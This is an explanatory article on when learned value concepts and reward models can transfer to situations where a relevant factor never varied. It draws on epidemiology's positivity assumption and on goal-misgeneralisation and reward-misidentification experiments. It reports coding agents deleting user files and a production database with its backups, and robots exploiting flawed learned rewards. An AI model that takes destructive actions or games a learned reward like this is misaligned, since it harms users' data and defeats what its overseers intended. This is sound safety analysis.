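# When learned value concepts can transport to situations where a relevant factor never varied

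## What is the problem with a factor that never varied?

Developers often want an AI system to apply a judgement that nobody has managed to write down as a rule, such as whether an answer is harmful or an action is acceptable. They usually collect examples that people have judged and train a model to reproduce those judgements. The result is a value concept, a learned rule or score that grades how acceptable or good a case is.

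If a factor that matters to a judgement was the same in every example used to learn a concept, the examples contain no information about how to judge cases where that factor differs. Epidemiologists face the same difficulty when they ask what a treatment would do for a kind of patient who never receives it. They use the term "positivity" for the condition that rules this difficulty out. The related theory of transportability is about when a result from one population can be used to compute the result for another.

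### How a model learns a value concept

In the simplest arrangement a person reads a description of each case and marks it acceptable or unacceptable, and a model learns to predict the mark. For the language models behind chatbots and assistants, developers more often collect comparisons. A person sees a prompt and two responses and picks the better one, which, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out, is often much easier than writing an ideal answer from scratch. The model that turns these choices into scores is a reward model. It usually rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

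$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ and $y'$ are the two responses, and $r$ is the score. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being chosen; a lead of 2 points gives the higher-scoring one a chance of about 88%. Training adjusts $r$ to make the choices people made as probable as possible. In practice, developers take a language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it on the comparisons. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts at this stage, according to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Developers then train a language model to produce responses that score well.

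The formula is old, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes it as the dominant formulation in reward modelling. *CDRRM* (2026) reports a shift towards reward models that write out their reasoning, or work through a list of criteria, before they grade. Such a model may draw on things it learned elsewhere. But if a list of criteria is extracted from comparisons in which some factor never varied, there is no particular reason to expect the list to include that factor.

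The formula contains only the difference between scores, so comparisons can never determine the scores themselves. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out that if a feature of the prompt raises or lowers the scores of both responses by the same amount, its effect cancels, and comparisons cannot reveal it even if the feature varies freely. Comparisons can reveal a feature that changes which response is better, or by how much. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar think prompt features mostly act this way, since the right degree of conciseness for a summary, for instance, is wrong for creative writing.

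### Two rules for deleting files

A factor is a feature of a situation that can take different values, and it is relevant if changing its value can change the correct judgement. The source population is the set of situations the judged examples came from, and the target population is the set of situations where the learned concept will be used. The support of a population is the set of combinations of factor values that have non-zero probability in it. A target case is off-support if its combination lies outside the source population's support.

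Now take an assistant that must learn which file deletions are acceptable. It learns from 1,000 judged cases. In some of them the user had asked for the deletion and in others not. A backup of the files existed in all 1,000, perhaps because whoever built the test machines took a snapshot of each one before the assistant touched it. Two rules are in play:

- Rule 1: a deletion is acceptable if the user asked for it.
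- Rule 2: a deletion is acceptable if the user asked for it and a backup exists.

Both rules fit all 1,000 cases. In the target population, 20% of cases have no backup, and the user asked for the deletion in 60% of cases, independently of whether there is a backup.

| User asked | Backup exists | In the source? | Share of target | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 48% | acceptable | acceptable |
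| no | yes | yes | 32% | unacceptable | unacceptable |
| yes | no | never | 12% | acceptable | unacceptable |
| no | no | never | 8% | unacceptable | unacceptable |

The rules differ in the third row, where the user asked and there is no backup. This row makes up 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, or 12%, of target cases. If Rule 2 is correct but the assistant has learned Rule 1, it will approve deleting the only copy of something in these cases. The opposite mistake is equally frequent but less harmful, because the assistant refuses or questions a request it should have carried out.

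Although the numbers are invented, this kind of case is real. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) warns that a simple instruction like "clean the folder" can mask commands that destroy data. Real cases also differ in whether a backup survives. Anthropic's assistant Claude deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor in Chicago, who later recovered the files through Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of the software company PocketOS, along with the backups, in a single call to the company's cloud provider, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The outage that followed lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production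 Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

### Why more of the same data does not help

It is tempting to treat the 12% as an ordinary estimation error that a larger dataset would shrink. With ordinary sampling error that works: a hundred times as many cases cut the typical error of an estimated proportion to a tenth. But Rule 1 and Rule 2 give the same verdict on every case that the source can produce. Whatever dataset comes out of the source, it is exactly as probable under one rule as under the other:

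$$\frac{P(\text{data} \mid \text{Rule 1})}{P(\text{data} \mid \text{Rule 2})} = 1$$

The ratio stays at 1 whether there are 1,000 cases or a billion, so someone who thought Rule 2 twice as likely as Rule 1 before seeing any data should still think so afterwards. A learner may well settle on one of the two rules, for instance because Rule 1 is shorter, but that preference comes from the learner and its background knowledge, not from the judgements.

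Testing on new cases from the source fails for the same reason, since both rules score 100%. Safety evaluations of finished systems have the same limitation. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive actions such as losing data. The comparison was informative about the conditions that occurred in the company's tests, but it doesn't show whether the result would hold if a condition that was the same in every test changed.

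Comparisons run into the same wall as labels. Let $A$ be 1 if the user asked and 0 otherwise, let $B$ be 1 if a backup exists, and let $d$ be the score for deleting the files minus the score for leaving them alone. With two yes-or-no factors, the most general form of $d$ is

$$d = \alpha + \beta A + \gamma B + \delta AB.$$

In the source $B$ is always 1, so this collapses to $d = (\alpha + \gamma) + (\beta + \delta)A$. The comparisons can determine the two sums, but no number of them can split either sum into its parts. The split matters once $B$ varies. If the second sum is all $\beta$, a request counts in favour of deletion with or without a backup, but if it is all $\delta$, a request counts only when there is a backup. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, makes the general point that a reward stands for whatever aspects of a response the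 annotators were using on the sampled cases.

The judged cases settle two rows of the table and leave two open. Each open row can go either way, so four rules fit the cases perfectly, including Rules 1 and 2. One of the four permits deletion whenever there is no backup. Common sense about backups excludes that rule, but nothing in the 1,000 judgements does. The number of rules that fit grows fast as factors are added. With ten yes-or-no factors, one of them constant and the other nine covered in every combination, 512 combinations remain unseen and $2^{512}$ rules fit the data.

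### Constant, rare and correlated factors

A factor that never varied is easy to confuse with two milder cases, and researchers who study machine learning under changed conditions often treat all three together.

When a factor value is rare, a larger sample will usually contain more examples of it. Suppose 1% of source cases had no backup, with requests as common as in the target. A sample of 1,000 would then contain about six cases in which the user asked and no backup existed, and a sample of 100,000 would contain about 600. A learner might neglect six cases, but more data would provide more evidence. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) describes a similarly imbalanced image dataset, in which birds and horses make up 500 of 5,000 training pictures and aeroplanes and cars make up the rest. A rare value can also appear constant. If only 0.1% of source cases had no backup, a sample of 1,000 would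 have about a 55% chance of containing no case in which the user asked and no backup existed. That sample would look just like the one in the running example, but here collecting more data would eventually help.

A factor may instead vary, but only together with another factor. In another dataset in *Accuracy on the Curve*, 88% of the cats are indoors and 88% of the dogs outdoors, so a classifier can do fairly well by looking at the background. It would get the remaining 12% wrong, but if the correlation were perfect, there would be no such errors to reveal the problem. Suppose the assistant's software makes a backup whenever the user requests a deletion and at no other time. Someone who checked each factor separately would then see that both requests and backups vary. The combination of a request and no backup still never occurs, and Rules 1 and 2 still fit every case. So does a new rule,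 "acceptable if a backup exists", which the original 1,000 cases would have refuted, since they include unrequested deletions that were backed up and judged unacceptable.

*A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) formally defines these conditions. Under "spurious correlation", factors are correlated in training but independent in the target. Under "low-data drift", a value is much rarer in training than in the target. "Unseen data shift" covers values with zero probability in training, but only if training included at least two other values. For example, a model trained to classify shapes in both red and blue has had a chance to learn that colour does not matter, and may then cope with green ones. A factor that never varied has only one value in training, so this definition excludes it. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines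 "attribute generalization" more broadly, requiring only that an attribute have zero probability in training and a positive probability in the target.

Neither taxonomy quite fits the deletion case, though, because both treat the shifting factor as a nuisance that a good model should learn to ignore. A model that has learned to ignore backups has learned Rule 1, which is the wrong rule if backups are relevant.

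The separation matters because results about one condition do not automatically hold for another. The argument that no amount of source data can distinguish between the rules applies to the constant factor and to any combination that a perfect correlation excludes. It does not apply to a rare value or an imperfect correlation, where the problem is statistical. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that perfectly correlated factors cannot be disentangled, whereas strongly correlated ones can be, given a great deal of data. Experiments that train models on strongly correlated features therefore measure how well models learn from limited evidence, and extending their results to a factor on which there is no evidence requires a further argument.

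Reweighting can correct for a rare combination of factors but not a missing one. Wiles and colleagues describe weighting each training example by the probability of its factor combination in the true population divided by that combination's probability in training. If the combination never appears in training, the denominator is zero and there is no example to weight. A constant factor is also harder to detect than a correlated one. A table of correlations shows which recorded factors vary together, but a constant factor correlates with nothing, and a developer who never thought about backups won't have a column for them.

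In real data, the line between a factor that never varies and one that rarely varies is not always sharp. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) uses a simulated task in which a robot feeds a patient with a spoon. Few of the example movements, if any, went behind the patient's head. For movements that stay in front of the face, a score for being close to the mouth and a score for moving further towards the back of the head give almost the same ranking.

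### What the answer depends on

Whether a learned value concept can be trusted in a new situation depends partly on which factors, and which combinations of them, the source covered. It also depends on how the target differs from the source. If only 1% of target cases lacked a backup, the two rules would disagree on 0.6% of all target cases instead of 12%. If every target case had a backup, the choice between the rules would make no practical difference.

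The last is what we are prepared to assume about how the factor acts. Without any assumption, the verdict is open for every target case that lacks a backup, which is 20% of the total. If we assume that losing the backup can never make an unacceptable deletion acceptable, then unrequested deletions are still unacceptable without a backup, because they were unacceptable with one. Only the requested deletions without a backup, 12% of the total, remain open. If we also assume that backups are irrelevant to the judgement, Rule 1 follows for every case. But someone who holds Rule 2 denies this second assumption, and the 1,000 cases cannot test it.

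## What is the positivity assumption, and what follows when it fails?

Epidemiologists can rarely choose who receives a treatment, so they often have to work out from existing records how patients would have fared under a treatment they did not get. Positivity is one of the assumptions that make this possible.

### A heart transplant example

*Causal Inference* (2024), the textbook by Miguel Hernán and James Robins, uses an invented study of 20 people, 13 of whom received a heart transplant. Seven of the 13 died (54%), compared with three of the seven who had no transplant (43%). Doctors gave transplants more often to patients in critical condition, who were more likely to die anyway, and this makes transplants look harmful.

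| Condition | Deaths with transplant | Deaths without transplant |
|---|---|---|
| Critical (12 people) | 6 of 9 | 2 of 3 |
| Not critical (8 people) | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

Within each row, the death rates are equal. To estimate the death rate if everyone had received a transplant, Hernán and Robins average the two death rates among transplant recipients, weighting each by the share of people in that condition: 0.6 × 6/9 + 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.5. The same calculation for people without transplants also gives 0.5, so transplants make no difference in this example.

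Let $T$ be the treatment a person received, $D$ the outcome, $z$ the person's recorded characteristics, and $D^t$ the outcome the person would have had under treatment $t$. The calculation then has three steps, which Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, set out as follows:

$$E[D^t] = \sum_z E[D^t \mid z]\,P(z) = \sum_z E[D^t \mid T=t, z]\,P(z) = \sum_z E[D \mid T=t, z]\,P(z)$$

The first equality is ordinary probability. The second needs exchangeability: among people with the same characteristics, those who received the treatment would have fared under it, on average, just as the others would have. The last needs consistency, which means that a person who received treatment $t$ had the outcome $D^t$. Positivity is the condition that

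$$P(T=t \mid z) > 0 \quad \text{for every } z \text{ with } P(z) > 0.$$

When positivity fails, the formula requires an average over a group with no members. Suppose doctors had given transplants to all 12 critical patients. The study would then have no data on $q$, the death rate among critical patients who go without a transplant. The overall death rate without transplants would be 0.4 × 1/4 + 0.6 × $q$. Since $q$ could be anywhere between 0 and 1, the overall rate could be anywhere between 10% and 70%. If two thirds of the critical patients still died after their transplants, a transplant might multiply the overall risk of death by five or cut it by 29%.

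Software may not warn the analyst when positivity fails. A common alternative method, inverse probability weighting, gives more weight to people whose treatment was unusual for someone with their characteristics. Hernán and Robins show that the basic form of this method still returns a number when positivity fails. Here it would return 10%, the answer we would get by assuming that no critical patient would have died without a transplant.

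Positivity has to hold only for the characteristics needed for exchangeability. In Hernán and Robins's transplant example, it doesn't matter whether people with blue eyes had a chance of treatment, because eye colour affects neither who gets a transplant nor who dies.

The pairing of positivity with exchangeability goes back to *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies* (Rosenbaum and Rubin, 1983). The paper calls treatment assignment "strongly ignorable" if the potential outcomes are independent of the treatment given the recorded characteristics (exchangeability), and if the probability of treatment lies strictly between 0 and 1 for every set of those characteristics (positivity). A randomised experiment satisfies both conditions by design. In other studies, researchers have to justify both conditions, and often don't. The review *Causal inference using observational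 intensive care unit data* reports that 54 of the studies it covered (68%) did not mention positivity.

### Structural and random violations

In a 2010 commentary, "Positivity in practice", Daniel Westreich and Stephen Cole distinguished two kinds of violation. In a structural violation, often called "deterministic", the combination cannot occur. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* (Churilov, Hayward and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of specialised stroke ambulances, which treat only patients within their operating radius. We cannot learn how patients further away would fare in such an ambulance from their records, however many we collect. In a random, or "stochastic", violation, the combination could have occurred but by chance does not appear in the sample.

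The same dataset can fit either description. Zivich and colleagues give an invented table in which all 15 people who share a certain set of characteristics were treated. People like them may always be treated, or one in a hundred may go untreated and the sample happened to include none of them. Telling which is true requires knowing how the treatment decisions were made. The distinction is also sometimes a matter of degree. Doctors occasionally give penicillin to patients with a penicillin allergy by mistake, but Zivich and colleagues still count this case as structural.

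More data from the same source can fill a random gap, at least when the characteristics take few values. A statistical model can also fill it if the model's assumptions about the shape of the relationship are right. Handling a structural gap requires narrowing the question or using information from outside the source.

### The version for moving between populations

Someone who learns a value concept in one population and uses it in another needs a condition that links the two. Let $z$ now stand for a combination of factor values, such as "requested, no backup", and let $P_S$ and $P_T$ be the probabilities of combinations in the source and the target. The condition is

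$$P_T(z) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; P_S(z) > 0.$$

*A Unified Framework for the Transportability of Population-Level Causal Measures* (2025) also requires this of clinical trials, in that every kind of patient in the target population must have had some chance of being in the trial. *Regularizing Extrapolation in Causal Inference* (2025) describes a case where this requirement was not met. The goal was to apply results from a trial of medication for opioid addiction to a wider population, but the trial did not support conclusions about Hispanic women with a history of amphetamine and benzodiazepine use.

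Positivity is required in only one direction, as Webster-Clark, Breskin and colleagues (2025) emphasise in *Transporting*. Every combination of factors in the target must occur in the source, but the source may contain combinations that the target lacks, since they get zero weight in any average over the target. An assistant that learned from deletions with and without backups therefore has no coverage problem on machines that always have backups. *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (2021) states a stricter, two-sided condition for the case where the study sample is not a subset of the target, but the one-sided condition is enough for averages over the target.

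As in the blue eyes example, only some factors matter. *Transportability Analyses in Comparative Effectiveness Research* (Adamson, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a framework endorsed by the International Society for Pharmacoepidemiology, requires coverage of "effect modifiers", the characteristics that change how well a treatment works. For learned value concepts, the counterpart of an effect modifier is a relevant factor.

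Coverage alone does not justify the transfer. People must also judge a given combination the same way in both populations. If $J$ is 1 when a person judges a case acceptable and 0 otherwise, the two conditions together allow the share of acceptable target cases to be computed from source judgements:

$$\theta = \sum_z P_T(z)\,E_S[J \mid z]$$

### Two worlds with the same source data

Hernán and Robins call a quantity identifiable under a set of assumptions if the distribution of the observed data is compatible with only one value of it. One can therefore prove that a quantity is not identifiable by constructing two worlds that satisfy the assumptions and produce the same distribution of observed data but differ in the quantity.

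Suppose positivity fails at a combination $z^*$, so that $P_T(z^*) > 0$ but $P_S(z^*) = 0$. Let $m(z)$ be the probability that a person judges a case with combination $z$ acceptable, and assume that $m$ is the same in source and target.

1. Choose any values of $m$ for the combinations other than $z^*$, and use them in both worlds. In World 1 set $m(z^*) = 0$, so that everyone rejects such cases. In World 2 set $m(z^*) = 1$, so that everyone accepts them.
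2. The probability that a source case has combination $z$ and receives judgement $j$ is $P_S(z)$ times the probability of $j$ given $z$. Away from $z^*$ both terms are the same in the two worlds. At $z^*$ the product is zero in both, because $P_S(z^*) = 0$. The source distributions are therefore identical.
3. A sample of any size then has the same distribution in both worlds. So does the output of any estimator, since an estimator is a function of the sample, possibly with some random numbers added. Unjudged cases from the target do not help either, because $P_T$ is the same in both worlds.
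4. The share of acceptable target cases nevertheless differs between the worlds, by exactly $P_T(z^*)$.

No estimator can therefore be accurate in both worlds. The distances from any estimate to the two true values add up to at least $P_T(z^*)$, so in at least one world the average error is at least half of $P_T(z^*)$, however large the sample. For requested deletions without a backup, which make up 12% of target cases, that is 6 percentage points. Similarly, if a procedure classifies such a deletion as acceptable with probability $q$, it is wrong with probability $q$ in World 1 and $1-q$ in World 2, so in at least one world it is wrong at least half the time.

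The freedom used in step 1 is a standard fact of probability theory. Dawid and Constantinou (2014), in *A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability*, point out that a conditional expectation is not unique on events of probability zero and can be changed there arbitrarily. This is usually harmless because the changed values don't affect any average over the same distribution, but it does harm when someone averages over a different distribution that gives those events positive probability.

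The proof leaves one way out, which is to adopt an assumption that one of the worlds violates.

### Why a near-violation is a different problem

If $P_S(z^*)$ is tiny but not zero, the two worlds no longer produce the same source distribution, and with enough data the judgements would reveal which world is real. The answer is identified, but it may be very imprecise. With $n$ source cases, about $nP_S(z^*)$ have the rare combination, and their contribution to the variance of the estimated $\theta$ is roughly

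$$P_T(z^*)^2 \,\frac{m(z^*)\,\big(1-m(z^*)\big)}{n\,P_S(z^*)}.$$

Suppose requested deletions without a backup make up 12% of the target, and people are evenly split on them. If they also make up 12% of a source of 1,000 cases, about 120 such cases inform the estimate, and they contribute about 0.5 percentage points to its standard error. If they make up 0.6% of the source, only six such cases inform the estimate, and the contribution is about 2.4 points. Restoring the original precision would take a source of 20,000 cases. As $P_S(z^*)$ approaches zero, the variance grows without limit.

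Zivich and colleagues call a structural violation a problem of identifiability and a random one a problem of estimability, and they warn against expecting flexible machine learning to solve either. On their table with the 15 treated people, they estimated each person's probability of treatment with a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees. The analyst has to choose the minimum number of people in each final branch. With a minimum of ten, the estimates were close to those of a simple logistic regression. With a minimum of five, the forest could assign some people a zero probability of going untreated, and the calculation then divided by zero and gave no answer.

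A recent study of religion shows how a near-violation of positivity can force researchers to change their question. In *Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance*, Bulbulia, Davis and colleagues (2026) wanted to know how the well-being of New Zealanders who do not attend religious services would change if they all began to attend. Only 2–3% of non-attenders start in a given year, which the researchers judged too few to answer that question. They asked instead what would happen if each person's probability of staying away were divided by five. This is still a big change, since it raises a 3% chance of attending to about 81%. The data could support dividing by five, but not by ten.

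### From patients to pairs of texts

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar carry this framework over to preference learning. The labeller takes the place of the patient. The treatment is what the labeller sees, a prompt $X$ with two responses $Y$ and $Y'$, and the outcome is the label $L$, which is 1 if the labeller prefers $Y$. They write $L(x;y,y')$ for the label a person would give if shown those particular texts, whether or not the person ever sees them. Their first three assumptions are the familiar ones:

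1. Consistency: the recorded label is the one the person would give to the texts actually shown, $L = L(X;Y,Y')$.
2. Unconfoundedness: $L(x;y,y')$ is independent of $(X,Y,Y')$. What people would choose is unrelated to which texts they get, which is exchangeability under another name.
3. Positivity: $0 < P(X=x, Y=y, Y'=y') < 1$ for every prompt and every pair of responses.

Under these assumptions, Proposition 1 states that

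$$E[L(x;y,y')] = E[L \mid X=x, Y=y, Y'=y'].$$

The proportion of people who would prefer $y$ then equals the proportion who do prefer it among those shown that comparison. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this proportion also determines the difference between the two scores.

Assumption 3 is unworkable in practice. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 fragments. The assumption could still hold in theory for the responses, because a language model that samples from its whole vocabulary gives each one some tiny probability. But almost all of them will be missing from any dataset, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that often only one person has judged a given pair that is present. Rosenbaum and Rubin described the same difficulty on a smaller scale in 1983. They wrote that unless the characteristics take only a few values, everyone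 in most groups of people with the same characteristics will have had the same treatment, so some modelling is unavoidable.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore move the requirement from texts to features of texts:

4. Latent sufficiency: there are functions that turn a prompt into features $z^X$, and a prompt with its response into features $z^T$, such that the reward depends on the texts only through these features.
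5. Latent positivity: $0 < P(Z^X=z^X, Z^T=z^T, Z'^T=z'^T) < 1$ for every combination of prompt features and features of the two responses.

Proposition 2 replaces Assumption 3 with these two:

$$E[L(x;y,y')] = E[L \mid Z^X=z^X, Z^T=z^T, Z'^T=z'^T]$$

Texts with the same features get the same reward, so people's choices between old texts can be used to infer their choices between new texts with the same features. In the deletion example, the prompt has two features, whether the user asked and whether a backup exists, and each of the two responses has one, whether it deletes the files. That makes 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations, far fewer than the number of possible texts, and people need not have judged a request in exactly the same words. But the eight combinations without a backup still have probability zero in the source, so Assumption 5 fails.

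The two latent assumptions are in tension. A longer list of features makes sufficiency more believable, but each yes-or-no prompt feature doubles the number of combinations to cover, and each response feature quadruples it. Leaving the backup off the list removes the coverage problem, because requests do vary in the source, but the list is then no longer sufficient if backups matter. Webster-Clark and colleagues faced this trade-off when they extended results from a breast cancer trial to patients in a national registry. They adjusted for every measured variable associated with the outcome, which they noted makes positivity violations more likely.

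Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that their assumptions are sufficient for identification but not strictly necessary, and that weaker ones may be enough, particularly with data from several environments. The deletion example contains a simple case. If every comparison is between deleting the files and leaving them alone, two responses that both delete never appear together, and Assumption 5 fails for that reason too. We can still predict the result of that missing comparison, because under latent sufficiency the two responses have equal scores and the Bradley-Terry model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A failure of latent positivity prevents identification only where the remaining assumptions allow two worlds that fit the same data.

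### How far the analogy with medicine holds

The two-worlds proof works for any outcome that can be recorded, including a preference label. Preference data are easier to work with in one respect, because a labeller can judge the same deletion with and without a backup, while a patient cannot both have a transplant and go without one. Labellers may therefore be able to judge a combination that never occurs in the logs of real machines, if someone thinks to describe it. Hernán and Robins discuss experiments that give each person both treatments in turn, and one condition they set is that the earlier treatment has no lasting effect. Labellers may well break this condition by remembering their first answer and trying to be consistent with it.

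Consistency fails if a treatment comes in several versions with different effects, and Hernán and Robins warn that states such as obesity are often too loosely defined for quantitative causal questions. "No backup" is also loosely defined. The user may have declined a backup, or the backup may have failed without anyone noticing, and people might judge the two deletions differently. *Counterfactual prediction from machine learning models* adds that consistency also implies that one participant's treatment does not affect another's outcome and that taking part in a study does not itself change outcomes. Similar problems can arise in labelling. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar mention that labellers might systematically favour the response on the left.

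If labellers receive texts at random, disagreement between them does not undermine Proposition 1, but the proposition identifies the share of people who prefer a response, which need not behave like a single person's ranking. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar cite a 2024 result by Siththaranjan and colleagues that averaging over unrecorded differences between labellers amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option points for each alternative ranked below it. Suppose 60% of labellers rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. With two points for a first place and one for a second, B averages 1.4 points and A 1.2, although 60% of people prefer A to B. Without C in the comparisons, A would win. So when labellers disagree, a learned score can depend on which alternatives the source included, even if every factor varied.

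If labellers do not receive texts at random, exchangeability is in doubt as well. In one of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's examples, medical experts ask about niche topics and also prefer answers full of jargon. An analyst who knows who the experts are can study each group separately, but then positivity has to hold within each group. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also imagine one group of labellers who write ordinary requests and judge helpfulness, and another who write prompts meant to elicit harmful behaviour and judge harmlessness. The combined data include both kinds of prompt, but the kind never varies within a group, so the data contain nothing about how the first group would judge the second group's prompts.

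The analogy is weakest at the outcome. Whether a patient died does not depend on anyone's opinion of transplants, but a label is itself an opinion, which developers usually want as evidence of whether the deletion really was acceptable. Medical outcomes can be misrecorded too, and Churilov and colleagues list the absence of measurement error among the assumptions of causal inference. But a hospital can check a doubtful death against other records, while a developer with a doubtful value judgement can mostly only ask more people. If labellers tend to overlook missing backups, a source that covers every combination will yield accurate predictions of what they would say, including their mistakes.

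## What do trained models do when factors did not vary independently?

A neural network returns an output for every input, including kinds of input that never occurred in training. It therefore produces a judgement even when the training examples don't determine one. To find out how, researchers build training sets in which two factors always or usually occur together, then test the model on cases where they don't.

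Some of the clearest experiments used game-playing agents instead of judged examples. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, and training makes the rewarded ones more frequent. The reward replaces human judgement and, like that judgement, can leave it unclear which factor matters when the factors did not vary independently.

### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the agent starts on the left, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "get to the end" earned the same reward in every level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided obstacles competently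 but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, a failure they call goal misgeneralisation.

No training level had a coin anywhere else, so positivity failed strictly. The reward was not at fault, because it was correct in every level.

An agent that runs to the end of a level will pick up some coins by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and found that the agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 new levels. A crude program that only ever moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, so the agent's success rate is little evidence that it was seeking the coin. Armstrong and colleagues think the small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

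"Run to the end" can mean reaching the end wall or continuing to move right, and one network can learn both. The CoinRun network has an actor, which chooses the next move, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and that a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. They then made the end wall permeable. An agent that followed the critic's estimate would have stopped at the wall, but all 114 times the agent reached it, the agent passed through and kept going right.

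In another game, an agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training, the ratio of chests to keys was always two to one. In tests with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. It sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in the corner of the screen, which only displayed the keys it already had.

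### How much variation was enough

Langosco and colleagues also trained CoinRun agents with the coin placed at random in some levels. Randomizing its position in just 2% of levels, about 2,000 out of 100,000, greatly reduced how often the agent missed the coin, and larger shares helped more. Moving from 0% to 2% changes a strict violation of positivity into a near-violation, which a learner can overcome with enough examples.

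The 2% figure is not a general rule. In another of their experiments, a mouse trained to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, and enlarged the region in steps. The mouse did better as the region grew but, somewhat to their surprise, kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

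*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports a more encouraging CoinRun result. An agent trained with coins scattered over the rightmost 20% of each level went on to collect coins anywhere in the level. Positivity still failed strictly for the other 80%. A rule such as "collect coins near the end, and otherwise run to the end" would also have fitted the training levels, but the network learned the intended rule. This resembles the classifier that has seen only red and blue shapes but still classifies green ones correctly. When positivity fails, a model may still give the correct answer, but this is not guaranteed.

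### Colour, shape and luck

In a second maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained the mouse to reach a yellow diagonal line, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red line. Neither object had appeared in training, so this was another strict failure. The mouse chose the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those in which the red line blocked the way to the gem. It seemed to have learned the colour and ignored the shape.

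Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to find out why. The original software shrank each image before passing it to the agent, which made lines invisible about half the time and gems about 20% of the time. They therefore built simpler mazes in which both objects were always visible. They trained 100 agents in these mazes by the same procedure, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the network's starting weights and the training levels.

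Most of these agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, though several had no preference. But when the line was green, many preferred the line. This happens because the network receives an image as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow is red plus green, so an agent can detect a yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both, and training does not favor any of these options. An agent that relies on the green channel tends to pick a green line over a yellow gem, which looks like a preference for shape. In mazes with a black background, an agent's choice between a green and a red line accounted for 56% of the variance in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line, and the rest is unexplained.

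Of 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. A developer who tests one trained model thoroughly may therefore learn little about what the same training procedure would produce on another run.

### Reward models that pass their tests

The agents above had a correct reward throughout training. Tien and colleagues studied the earlier step, in which a reward model learns the reward from comparisons. Their comparisons came from a known "true" reward, so they could check both the learned reward and the behaviour it led to. For each of three simulated robot tasks, they used 52,326 comparisons and trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

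| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the bad behaviour higher than the good, so the robots had not simply failed to learn. The reaching robot folded its arm and spun very fast. In the comparisons, reward was slightly higher when the joints moved faster, so the model had learned a small bonus for speed, and the robot collected it by moving faster than anything in the data. In the feeding task, the model had learned the wrong score of the two described earlier, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

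In the feeding task, positivity nearly failed but still held, because the data included some positions beyond the mouth. The data contained no examples of the extreme spinning, although it was possible, so its absence looks more like a gap in the sample than a structural violation of positivity.

These experiments also show that the target population can depend on the learned reward. A robot trained on that reward searches for situations with high scores, and some scores are high because the model is wrong. An error that affects almost none of the source cases can then affect most of what the robot does. Test accuracy is measured on source cases, so it cannot reveal this effect. In experiments with simulated errors in the preferences, reward models with 99.5% accuracy on held-out comparisons sometimes led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5%.

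Tien and colleagues tried removing inputs that did not affect the true reward. The reaching robot improved almost in proportion to the number removed. The feeding robot did not, because its problem was with the spoon's position, which is relevant. In one version of the feeding task, hiding a relevant input, the food, from the reward model cut the robot's success from 97.3% to 4.0%, because the robot spilled the food while bringing the spoon to the mouth. Adding a penalty for straying from the training data made performance even worse.

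### Two qualities that usually go together

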